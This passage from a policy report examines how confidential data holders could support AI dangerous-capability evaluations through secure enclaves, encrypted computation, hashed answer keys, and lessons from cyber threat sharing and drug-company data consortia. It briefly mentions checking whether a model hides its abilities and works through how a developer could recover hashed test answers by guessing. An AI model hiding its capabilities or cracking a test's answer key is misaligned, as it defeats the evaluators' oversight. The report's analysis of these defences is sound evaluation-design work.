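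1. One party rents the enclave, usually from a cloud provider. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in its memory.
2. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short code that would change completely if anyone altered the software. The chip signs the hash with a key derived from its secret numbers.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they have inspected and approved. This check is called attestation.
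4. Each party sends its material through an encrypted connection.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results, shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

The parties have to inspect the software because an enclave would run even a program that copied the test to the AI company. But the code that runs a commercial model may be secret too. Trask and colleagues suggest that the company hide parts of its code, while a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

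*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a first pilot in 2024 by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The pilot used harmless stand-ins, with GPT-2, an old public model, replacing Claude and five rows of a public biology dataset replacing a secret test. Each side could download a made-up version of the other's material to write and check its code. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test.

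The next pilot protected real secrets. In August 2026 Google announced that two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that studies how to audit AI, used MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

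The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against its users, but the cloud provider in this test was also the company whose model was being tested, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Google's engineers found it too difficult to run Gemini using only public code, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the system software to check that it matched the published source. Trask and colleagues disclose these limitations and plan to address them. A drug company that saw Google as a competitor might insist on using another company's cloud. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's.

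Enclaves can also have flaws. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems of the kind used for enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not the people who run the data centre. An enclave is therefore strong protection against accidents and ordinary dishonesty, but weaker protection against a determined host.

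Running a model in an enclave usually slows it only slightly. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells enclave services, put it at 5–7% for ordinary use. The slowdown was about a third when Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, also recorded GLM-5.1's internal activity, as an evaluator might to check whether a model was hiding its abilities. Recording made the processors exchange many more small messages, and the enclave had to encrypt each one. That test also suggests enclaves can handle much larger models than Flash Lite, although the biggest may need many linked machines.

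Lawyers and programmers cost more than the slower computing, and Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. All the parties also have to be online at once, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a $10.9 million grant for development over two years, a sum that a single data holder would have no reason to pay.

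Neither pilot involved a company's private records. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that meet the security needs of both AI developers and data owners, and this work could eventually provide an example involving such records.

### Encrypted joint computation

A cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation also lets several parties compute a result together without putting their data in one place, not even in an enclave. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and gives the pieces to different computers.

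Suppose one party's secret is 7 and another's is 5, and they want the total. The first splits 7 into 52 and −45, and the second splits 5 into 30 and −25. One computer receives 52 and 30, which add up to 82. The other receives −45 and −25, which add up to −70. The two results add up to 12, the right total, but neither computer has received the 7 or the 5. The secrets stay safe unless the computers' owners combine their pieces.

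The computers must exchange messages to multiply, though not to add, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word. PUMA, a system published in 2023, needed about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours, and GLM-5.1 has about a hundred times as many parameters. Newer systems are faster, but Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large computations. Homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer calculate directly with encrypted numbers, has a similar problem.

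The method is practical for simple sums. Employers in Boston have used it to calculate the city's gender pay gap without showing anyone their payrolls. Several drug companies could combine a model's scores on their private tests and publish only the average. Each company would still have to run the model on its own test.

### Publishing scrambled answers

In Bricman's proposal, called hashmarking, an organiser publishes the questions in readable form but only hashes of the answers. A developer runs its model on the questions, hashes the model's answers in the same way and counts the matches. Websites check passwords like this so that a thief who steals the hashes does not immediately have the passwords. Hashmarking needs no special hardware, and the developer doesn't have to share its model.

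The experts hash their answers before sending them, so even the organiser never sees the answers themselves. To check quality, the organiser sends each question to the other experts, who hash their own answers, and keeps only the questions on which enough of them agree. This excludes facts that only one company knows, such as a drug company's unpublished result, because no other expert could confirm them.

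Anyone can also try to guess the answers by hashing each term in a list of plausible ones and looking for a match. If the list has 10,000 terms and each takes one second to check, trying them all takes just under three hours. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hashing method, which takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. The table shows how long one core would need to try every possibility.

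| Type of answer | Plausible answers | At one second each | At one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| A toxicity figure with two significant digits, across a millionfold range | 540 | 9 minutes | 9 hours |
| A term from a specialist vocabulary | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 days |
| One of 100 million catalogued compounds | 100 million | 3.2 years | 190 years |

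An attacker who rents 1,000 cores can divide all these times by 1,000. The seven days become ten minutes, and the 190 years become about ten weeks. Bricman's method mixes each question into the hash of its answer, so the attacker has to start again for every question, but that only multiplies the work by the number of questions. With 500 questions and 10,000 plausible terms for each, trying every term with the slow method would take about 83,000 core-hours, which costs about $2,500 at three cents per core-hour.

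A language model can make guessing much faster by putting the most likely answers first. A model that usually gets a question wrong might still include the right answer among its best 100 guesses, which one processor core could check in under two hours. Bricman recognises this problem, but argues that a model that can narrow the search this well already has some of the knowledge, and that an attacker might find it easier to learn the answer elsewhere. The second point is less reassuring if the answer exists only in a company's private files.

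Hashing protects only answers that are hard to guess. It also requires each answer to have exactly one correct spelling, because changing a single character produces a different hash. A long, unusual chemical structure written in a standard notation might meet both conditions. Toxicity measurements wouldn't, although they are among the data that evaluators would find hardest to replace.

Two other problems would remain even with perfect answers. The questions are public, so they can draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests adding many less sensitive questions as decoys, but if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% overall and still get all of that 10% wrong. Developers could also lie about their scores. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, might eventually prevent this, but the tools were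 not ready when Bricman wrote.

A data holder can protect its answers more simply by sending out the questions and marking the replies itself. An attacker then can't test thousands of guesses in private, because the data holder controls how many replies it marks. But the data holder has to provide staff for every test, and the AI company still sees the questions.

### What the methods leave unsolved

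Model outputs can reveal the data. A model explaining why an experiment failed will usually describe the experiment, so anyone who reads its answer learns much of the question. The AI company's safety team may still need to read such answers, because a total score doesn't show which dangerous tasks the model can do. Even totals can leak information. If a developer changes one answer and the score rises from 61 to 62, it knows the new answer is right. The data holder can limit the number of runs and release rounded scores, but then small differences between models disappear.

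Hiding the questions from the AI company also means the company has to expose its model or trust whoever hosts it. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside testers with deeper access could work out secret details of a model's design, or carry what they learn from one AI company to another. They think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably manage these risks. The AI company still has to agree, and may see little reason to if it has never worked with the data holder.

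Outsiders can't check the quality of a secret test. Attestation can prove that a particular test ran on a particular model, but not that the answer key was right. A mistake like the one in CyberSOCEval's code could go unnoticed, although a second expert could review the whole test under a confidentiality agreement. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when an evaluator says a model lacks a dangerous ability. That is sensible, because a badly written test can easily produce a low score, and publishing details is less risky if the model really can't do the task.

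Finally, someone has to grade free-form answers. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them by hand, so the people running the test saw both the prompts and the answers. MLCommons normally uses a group of specially trained AI models as graders, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* An evaluator could put similar graders inside the enclave, but a general grader may not be able to tell whether an answer about a company's unpublished work is correct. The company's own scientists could, and they could read the questions without any new disclosure, but the company would need secure rooms and careful rules for handling dangerous answers.

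## What does the sharing of cyber threat intelligence show?

Companies that defend computer networks have exchanged information about attacks for decades. In the United States, the government has offered them legal protection and a free exchange service, and a group of security vendors requires its members to contribute. Their experience is some of the best evidence on how data holders respond to such arrangements.

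### What organisations share, and through which bodies

The simplest thing to share is an indicator, such as the network address of a server that sends out malicious software. A company that receives the address can block it within seconds. The indicator is more useful with context, such as who uses the server, which industries they attack, and when it was last seen active. Without context, the company can't tell whether the address is still dangerous or whether blocking it would cut off harmless websites on the same server. Fuller reports that describe an attacker's methods take longer to write, but methods are harder for the attacker to change than addresses.

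Much of this information passes through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), each of which serves one industry. American financial companies started the first in 1999. Members of an ISAC tend to use similar equipment and face the same attackers, so one bank's warning is often relevant to another bank. Members usually pay a fee and decide for themselves what to contribute.

Some threat intelligence is collected automatically. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven US departments and agencies, describes an Energy Department programme that places devices at the edges of networks. The devices gather indicators, and the programme sends reports back to the industry. Once a company has agreed to host a device, it doesn't need to decide on each contribution separately.

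The government's own exchange is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016 and runs through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that an organisation joins by signing an agreement and connecting a server, which exchanges indicators with the government's server in real time. CISA removes the contributor's name before passing an indicator on. AIS is free, and participants don't have to contribute indicators.

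The Cyber Threat Alliance, the non-profit that Michael Daniel runs, takes the opposite approach. Its members are security vendors, who must contribute to keep their access.

### The 2015 Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to deal with companies' legal worries. It covers sharing with the government and between companies. The table lists its main protections, which the Congressional Research Service and the security think tank CNAS (2026) describe.

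| A company's worry | Protection under the Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sues it for sharing | It isn't liable for sharing that follows the Act | For sharing with the government, the strongest protection applies to Homeland Security's official channels |
| Sharing with competitors looks like collusion | Sharing threat information doesn't break antitrust law | Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts are still illegal |
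| A journalist or competitor requests the information | Federal and state disclosure laws don't apply to it | Only information shared under the Act qualifies |
| A regulator uses the information against it | Regulators can't use it in proceedings against the company | Regulators can still use evidence they get elsewhere |

A company also doesn't lose its trade-secret protection by giving information to the government under the Act. Monsanto had no such assurance for some of the pesticide data it submitted.

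To qualify, the information must concern a cyber threat or a defence against one. The legal definition of an indicator is broad and includes ways of defeating a security control and the harm an attack caused, as well as addresses and file fingerprints. Sharing is voluntary, but a company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

Privacy was one of the main objections when Congress debated the bill. The inspectors general reported no known harm to Americans' privacy or civil liberties from sharing under the Act in 2023 and 2024, and no complaints that anyone had failed to remove personal information. A law can therefore encourage large-scale sharing without obviously harming privacy, at least when the material is mostly technical.

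### The lapses

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years. It expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for months at a time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of both lapses.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
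| Until January 30, 2026 | In force after a first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed for three days |
| Until September 30, 2026 | In force after a second extension |
| Until December 11, 2026 | In force after a third extension |

The third extension was part of a temporary government funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

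The dispute is over a condition that has little to do with threat intelligence. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says he will support a long renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A ten-year extension has support in both parties, and the Trump administration's cyber officials want one too.

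On November 1, 2026, 35 industry groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked Congress to put a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have to share information faster, and that companies need legal certainty to do so. The House version of the bill contains the extension, but the Senate version doesn't.

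### Did sharing fall when the protection lapsed?

The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might share less if the Act expired. There is little evidence of what actually happened. Daniel told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. This is one person's impression, though he is well placed to judge.

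A real effect might not have shown up for several reasons. The longer lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively, as one Senate bill would have done. Information that companies had shared before the Act expired stayed protected. Daniel's members have to contribute to stay in his alliance, so they may be among the last companies to stop sharing.

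Daniel did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. The effect on newcomers matters more for AI evaluations than the behaviour of established members, because almost every data holder would be contributing for the first time. A company that already has a sharing system, trained staff and signed agreements may keep sharing through a short lapse, but one with none of these can easily wait another year.

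Even a measured fall in sharing would be hard to attribute to the Act's lapse. Daniel also said that CISA was sending out fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to federal staff and budgets. Companies might therefore have received less information in 2026 even if the Act had never lapsed.

### What happened to the free service

The record on AIS is longer than the record on the lapses, and most of it comes from years when the Act was fully in force. The figures below are from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG). The indicator counts include defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

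| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants in AIS fell by more than half and the number of indicators fell by 93%. Most of the drop in indicators came from one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million and then stopped. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. So the largest contributor to leave was a government agency, which had no reason to fear customer lawsuits.

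The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on poor recruitment. CISA had no strategy for finding and keeping contributors, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explaining why. At least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. However, half the participants had already left by the end of 2021, so the pause in promotion can't explain most of the decline.

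Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of AIS's public collection, which is open to all participants, and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so CISA probably counted the same ones twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, and the public collection would have grown only from about 514,000 indicators to 545,000.

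Even the earlier totals are uncertain. The DHS inspector general tried to check the counts for 2019 and 2020 but found CISA's records contradictory and incomplete (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022). In 2018, CISA had shut down the dashboard that produced such figures because it was short of staff.

### Why so few participants contributed

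Most organisations that joined AIS only received information. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did so in 2018. The theory of free riding predicts this result when a service gives contributors and non-contributors the same benefits.

Free riding is only one explanation. A small company may never discover an attack that others haven't already seen. Some organisations could email a report but lacked the staff or software to convert it into the format AIS requires. Some federal agencies were happy to share with American companies but worried about the foreign organisations that also receive AIS data. Others preferred to share only within their own sector, but AIS had no separate collections for individual sectors.

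CISA also gave AIS little staff time. Nobody worked on it full time in 2017 or 2018, and its manager spent half her time on it in the first year and a fifth in the second. Participants asked for training, help with incompatible files, and a better way to send CISA feedback.

The poor quality of the indicators gave organisations another reason to lose interest. In the 2020 report, 11 of the 17 participants who gave feedback said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do. Two years later, participants complained of false alarms, some about addresses that turned out to be harmless. Acting on a bad indicator can harm a company more than ignoring it, because the company might block its own customers.

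CISA responded in March 2022 with a new version of AIS that had more room for context. It also began scoring each indicator, based partly on whether other sources supported it, so that recipients could filter out the weaker ones. Participants who spoke to the inspector general for the 2025 report called AIS useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 organisations the inspector general approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

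AIS is free to its users but costs about $1 million a month to run. That is roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. This figure overstates the cost of reaching each organisation, because some participants pass the data on to many others.

Legal protection and free membership did not attract many contributors to AIS. The inspector general does not list fear of legal claims among the main reasons for AIS's troubles. The Act may have largely removed that fear, or companies may have had other reasons to stay away.

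### The case for the law

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, takes a more favourable view. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that the Act and the policies that followed it "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. Before the Act, companies and other outside organisations had no readily available way to share threat information. The Act led to automated tools for doing so, and agencies also share information by email, in written reports, on websites and in person.

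The inspectors general of the seven departments and agencies also found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. This is compatible with AIS's poor record because AIS is only one channel. A bank that warns other banks through its ISAC can rely on the Act's protections even if it has never connected to AIS, so a count of AIS indicators leaves out much of what the Act may have achieved.

Neither review can show how much companies would have shared without the Act. ISACs existed long before 2015, and security vendors were already exchanging information. The Act probably made sharing easier, but nobody has a comparison group of similar American companies without its protections. The lapses came closest to an experiment, but they were short and produced few public measurements.

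GAO addressed the subject again in a report on AI and cybersecurity on November 20, 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability is a major reason organisations are reluctant to share information about AI tools. They also said AI-specific threats are difficult to report under the 2015 Act because it was written before generative AI existed. Long-term liability protection is one of the report's 16 policy options.

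Daniel thinks the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He suggests renewing the current law for a few years while Congress works on the changes.

### An alliance that requires contributions

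The Cyber Threat Alliance addresses free riding by requiring members to contribute in return for access. Under an early version of its rules, a member earned 5 points for each new indicator and 10 for each piece of context. A member that shared three new indicators with two pieces of context each earned 75 points, 15 for the indicators and 60 for the context.

Members value access because it gives them information that other members have. In May 2018, for example, Cisco shared its findings about VPNFilter with fellow members before publishing them. VPNFilter was malicious software that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices. The other vendors could prepare protection for their customers before the attackers knew anyone had noticed them.

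The scoring rule also addressed AIS's main quality problem. The alliance gave twice as many points for a piece of context as for an indicator, so members had a reason to explain what they had found. But a member could still score well with material of little use to anyone.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Three new indicators, each with two pieces of context | 3 × 5 + 6 × 10 | 75 |
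| Fifteen new indicators with no context | 15 × 5 | 75 |
| One new indicator that exposes a major attack, with two pieces of context | 5 + 2 × 10 | 25 |
| A thousand new indicators from an automatic scanner, with no context | 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 |

The rule gives the scanner's output 200 times as many points as the discovery of a major attack. Raising the points for context would help only partly, because software can add routine labels to thousands of indicators. Any rule that only counts items has this weakness, whatever its weights. An alliance could instead give points when other members confirm an indicator or use it to stop an attack, and deduct points for false alarms. This would be slower and would require members to report back.

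A minimum contribution also limits who can join. A large security vendor can meet the requirement with data it already has, because it sees new attacks every day on its customers' machines, but a hospital or a small manufacturer usually can't. Those organisations may need warnings the most, and a free service like AIS can reach them where an alliance of vendors can't. The alliance's members were probably also more willing to share than the average AIS participant, so its rule probably isn't the only reason they contributed.

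### What carries over to AI evaluations

A data holder that contributes to a dangerous capability evaluation gets less in return than a member of the alliance does. An indicator helps every recipient at once, and a vendor that shares one can receive dozens in return. A drug company that gives an evaluator fifty toxicity results gets nothing comparable, because it has no use for another company's test questions.

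Sharing the test among all the contributors would also be dangerous, since every extra copy could leak. An evaluator wants as few people as possible to see a hazardous question, whereas the alliance's members want an indicator to spread quickly to everyone who can block an attack.

Threat intelligence also loses its value faster than toxicity data. Attackers may abandon an address within days, so a vendor that shares it early gives up little, and one that waits too long has nothing worth sharing. A toxicity result can stay valuable for decades, and a company can't quickly replace one that leaks, so it has more to lose by sharing and less reason to share soon.

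The difference is smaller for tests of cyberattacks. Suppose a vendor has the full record of a break-in from two years ago. The addresses in it are no longer useful for blocking attacks, but the order of the attacker's steps could still help an evaluator design a realistic test. Sharing it would give competitors little they could sell, though the vendor would still need to protect the customer's identity.

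A contribution requirement would make more sense among evaluators, or among AI companies that run their own tests. An AI company could contribute its private questions about cyberattacks and get access to its competitors' questions in return, much as vendors exchange indicators. The evaluator running the exchange could keep the questions secret and return only scores. This might produce more tests, but it wouldn't bring in knowledge that only a drug company or a government laboratory has.

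Any such exchange would need a better measure of contributions than the number of questions. An evaluator can check whether independent experts agree on the answer to each question, and whether stronger models get it right more often than weaker ones. For a benchmark built from private results, the evaluator could also check that a contributor hadn't sent only its least informative records.

AIS also shows the danger of relying on one large contributor. If one company wrote 89% of a test, the test would mostly cover the problems that company knew about, and the evaluator would struggle to replace old questions if the company left. Ten companies supplying 30 questions each would give a more varied test than one supplying 300, though the evaluator would have to negotiate ten agreements.

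The lesson that transfers most easily is that contributors need practical help. Many AIS participants had useful information but no staff to put it into the right format. A biosafety officer who knows why a procedure tends to fail is equally unlikely to write a multiple-choice question with a tested answer key. An evaluator could interview the officer for an hour, write the question, and send it to the company's lawyers for approval. It could later tell the company whether the question was useful, feedback that CISA's participants often never received on the information they shared.

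## What do pharmaceutical and clinical data consortia show?

For more than fifteen years, drug companies have pooled confidential data, including the kind of unpublished toxicity results that evaluators would find hard to replace.

### Pooling old toxicity studies

In January 2010, 13 drug companies, several universities and some small software firms started eTOX, a project to predict from a molecule's structure which organs it might damage. About 35% of drug projects fail because of toxicity found in animal studies, according to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012). The companies had thousands of these studies, mostly on paper or in PDF files. None of the 13 could search its own archive to find, for example, which kind of liver damage was most common in rats. Joining would therefore give a company its own records in usable form, as well as a view of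 its competitors'.

The first budget was €13 million for five years (IMIM, 2010), and the project ran for seven. The European Union contributed money, and the drug companies contributed mainly staff time and other resources.

Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that had already run smaller exchanges of safety data, acted as honest broker and signed a separate confidentiality agreement with each company. Each company then sorted its own data into four levels, described in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases et al., 2014).

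| Level | Who could see the toxicity results | Who could see the molecule's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone who asked | Anyone who asked |
| Non-confidential | All members | All members |
| Confidential | All members | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who signed a secrecy agreement |
| Private | The owner | The owner |

The private level is the most relevant to AI evaluations. Companies never shared this data, but they used it internally to check the project's prediction models. A data holder could test an AI model on its own premises in much the same way.

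The shared database grew slowly at first.

| Date | Reports available for sharing | In the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | 2,091 | 15 reports |
| End of 2012 | 2,904 | 1,073 study records on 160 compounds |
| August 2014 | Not stated | 4,291 study records on 1,403 compounds |
| December 2016 | More than 7,500 | 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds |

Three years after eTOX started, only half the companies had anything in the database. Legal clearance was one cause, because most companies needed permission from their heads of research and patent departments for each molecule or report. Briggs, in *Big data for understanding small molecules; a case study*, writes that legal departments see the risks of sharing but not the benefits, and so refuse by default. The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) says that clearance kept model builders waiting for data, but doesn't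 give an average time.

Both clearance and data extraction caused delays. By early 2012, companies had sent 1,648 reports to contractors, who had finished extracting the data from only 106. An evaluator that asks for old records could face the same problem even if the lawyers agree immediately.

Companies also disagreed about what was sensitive. Some worried most about drugs already on sale, and others about drugs in development. Even an abandoned molecule could become valuable again if somebody found a new use for it. Bayer saved time by creating a general permission procedure that considered whether a compound was on sale, abandoned, still in development or the subject of product liability claims.

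According to *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*, by Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, the companies overcame their reluctance with help from the consortium agreement, the honest broker and the option to install the finished system behind their own firewalls. Trust also grew as people worked together, and each company that joined in made it easier for the next. Pathologists in different companies described the same damage in different words, so the members also had to agree on vocabulary, and they matched 105,000 expressions to 7,300 standard terms.

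The members of eTOX got something useful in return. Researchers at one company found that more than 15% of the compounds in the database acted on a target that other companies had also worked on. They could check whether those compounds had caused the same damage, which would suggest that the target itself was the problem. A company would normally be very reluctant to give competitors this kind of knowledge about dead ends, but in eTOX each company gave it to 12 others and received it from them.

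When the grant ended in December 2016, the project's small software firms began selling access to the system. A board of users was to set the fees, taking into account each customer's size and any new data it contributed. The original proposal had no plan for the period after the grant, and the final report advises later projects to make one earlier.

### Four questions for the lawyers

Many of the same people then ran a larger project, eTRANSAFE, which added clinical data to find out how well animal studies predict harm to patients. Companies donated data faster than they had before. But *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that halfway through the project, 91% of the donated animal data was off limits to the other members. The amount of data donated to a consortium can therefore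 be much larger than the amount its members can use.

The project surveyed its companies and found substantial agreement on how to decide what to share. Lhasa Limited lists the criteria as four steps:

1. Is the data already public?
2. Is it still of strategic interest to the company?
3. Is there a possible intellectual-property or legal conflict?
4. Can the company change the classification later, so that it can share the data then?

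Some companies made these questions a standard procedure and could answer requests more effectively. The four invented cases below show how a company might apply them.

| Compound | Already public? | Still of interest? | Conflict? | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug on sale whose animal studies are published | Yes | Yes | No | Share everything |
| A candidate in a current project | No | Yes | No | Share with key details removed, and review in five years |
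| An old candidate developed with a partner | No | No | Yes | Wait for the partner's permission |
| A candidate abandoned in 2005 because it damaged nerves | No | No | No | Share everything |

As the last row shows, none of the four questions covers whether the data could help someone cause harm, so a molecule that a company dropped because it was too poisonous could pass all of them. That omission may have been reasonable in a closed group of drug companies. An AI evaluator would need to add a question about hazards, and a worrying answer to it should outweigh the other answers.

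The second row describes what the project called partial sharing. The company removes the molecule's structure, names and target, the diseases it might treat and the company's own name, but shares the rest of the study. Other members can still use the untreated animals as a comparison group, or contact the owner through the broker about a rare finding. The company can release more as the data becomes less sensitive. But partial sharing would not help an evaluator test whether an AI model can predict toxicity, because the model needs the molecule's structure to do so.

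Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *eTRANSAFE*, describe a version of the free-riding problem. A company's risk grows with the amount of data it shares, so each member does best by contributing as little as possible while others contribute a lot. They recommend one legal agreement, approved by senior managers and based on criteria that everyone accepts, instead of case-by-case permission. They also think an honest broker earns trust more easily if it is a non-profit that some members already know, has no conflict of interest, and improves the data it holds.

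The project eventually shared more than 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (2025). About 6,500 of the studies in its system came from eTOX, so the earlier companies' work remained available after the first grant ended.

### Training a model without pooling the data

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies tried a different approach in a project called MELLODDY. They used federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its raw data. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain how it worked:

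1. Each company converted its records to a common format on its own premises. It replaced each molecule's structure with a "fingerprint", a list of numbers describing its chemical features, and removed the names of the laboratory tests.
2. It put the converted data in a cloud account that it controlled, with no internet access.
3. Every company started with a model in two parts. The shared part learned general patterns in how molecules behave. The private part turned those patterns into predictions for the company's own laboratory tests, and the other companies never saw it.
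4. Each company ran the model on a small batch of its data and calculated how to adjust the model to reduce its errors. It adjusted the private part itself and sent the adjustments for the shared part, in scrambled form, to a central server.
5. The server added up the adjustments and sent back the total. Every company made the same change to its copy of the shared part, then moved on to the next batch.

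The scrambling relied on random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three companies want to change one number in the model by 4, −1 and 3, a total of 6. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own, so the total is still 6.

| Company | Real adjustment | With B or A | With C or A | With C or B | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
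| A | 4 | +50 | +20 | | 74 |
| B | −1 | −50 | | +70 | 19 |
| C | 3 | | −20 | −70 | −87 |

The server receives 74, 19 and −87, which still add up to 6, but the server can't use them to calculate any company's real adjustment. In MELLODDY, each company added another secret number that only the companies could remove, so the server couldn't read the total either.

The companies needed this protection because someone who saw a single company's adjustments could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular molecule. With scrambling, a dishonest member might still discover that somebody had used the molecule, but not which company. Scrambling protects less if one company leaves, because the others can compare the totals before and after. The project's risk analysis suggested letting companies join or leave only in groups.

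An outside firm audited the system's security, and each company's own experts reviewed the findings. After that, at least three drug companies had to check every change to the code. Hideyoshi Fuji of the drug company Astellas told MELLODDY that his company had at first doubted the method could protect its data. Frequent discussions with a scientist at Janssen, another member, helped overcome those doubts.

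### How much the companies gained

Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023) report in *MELLODDY* that the training used more than 2.6 billion data points from over 40,000 laboratory tests and 21 million molecules. Most were quick screening results used only as extra training material. The companies judged the model on the more careful measurements, which numbered roughly 100 million.

Every company ended up with better models than it could train alone, but the improvements were small. The new models typically closed 4% of the gap between the company's old model and a perfect one at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% at estimating how active they were. The old models typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on the sorting task, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. A typical gain on this task would raise a score of 0.70 to about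 0.71.

More encouragingly, the gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions also grew, by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the later review. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less each time.

VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* puts the budget at €18.4 million. The drug companies contributed €10 million, the chip maker Nvidia €120,000, and public grants the rest. Computing cost $1.2 million in the final year. Training one version of the model could take from a day and a half to nearly eleven days. When something broke, only the affected company's staff could enter its system. One company's mistake could mean extra work for all ten.

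Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, also said in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) that companies that contributed a lot of data benefited less than those that contributed a little. The scrambling made this imbalance hard to correct because it hid how useful each company's adjustments were, along with the adjustments themselves. A consortium that wanted to pay members according to their contributions would need another way to measure those contributions.

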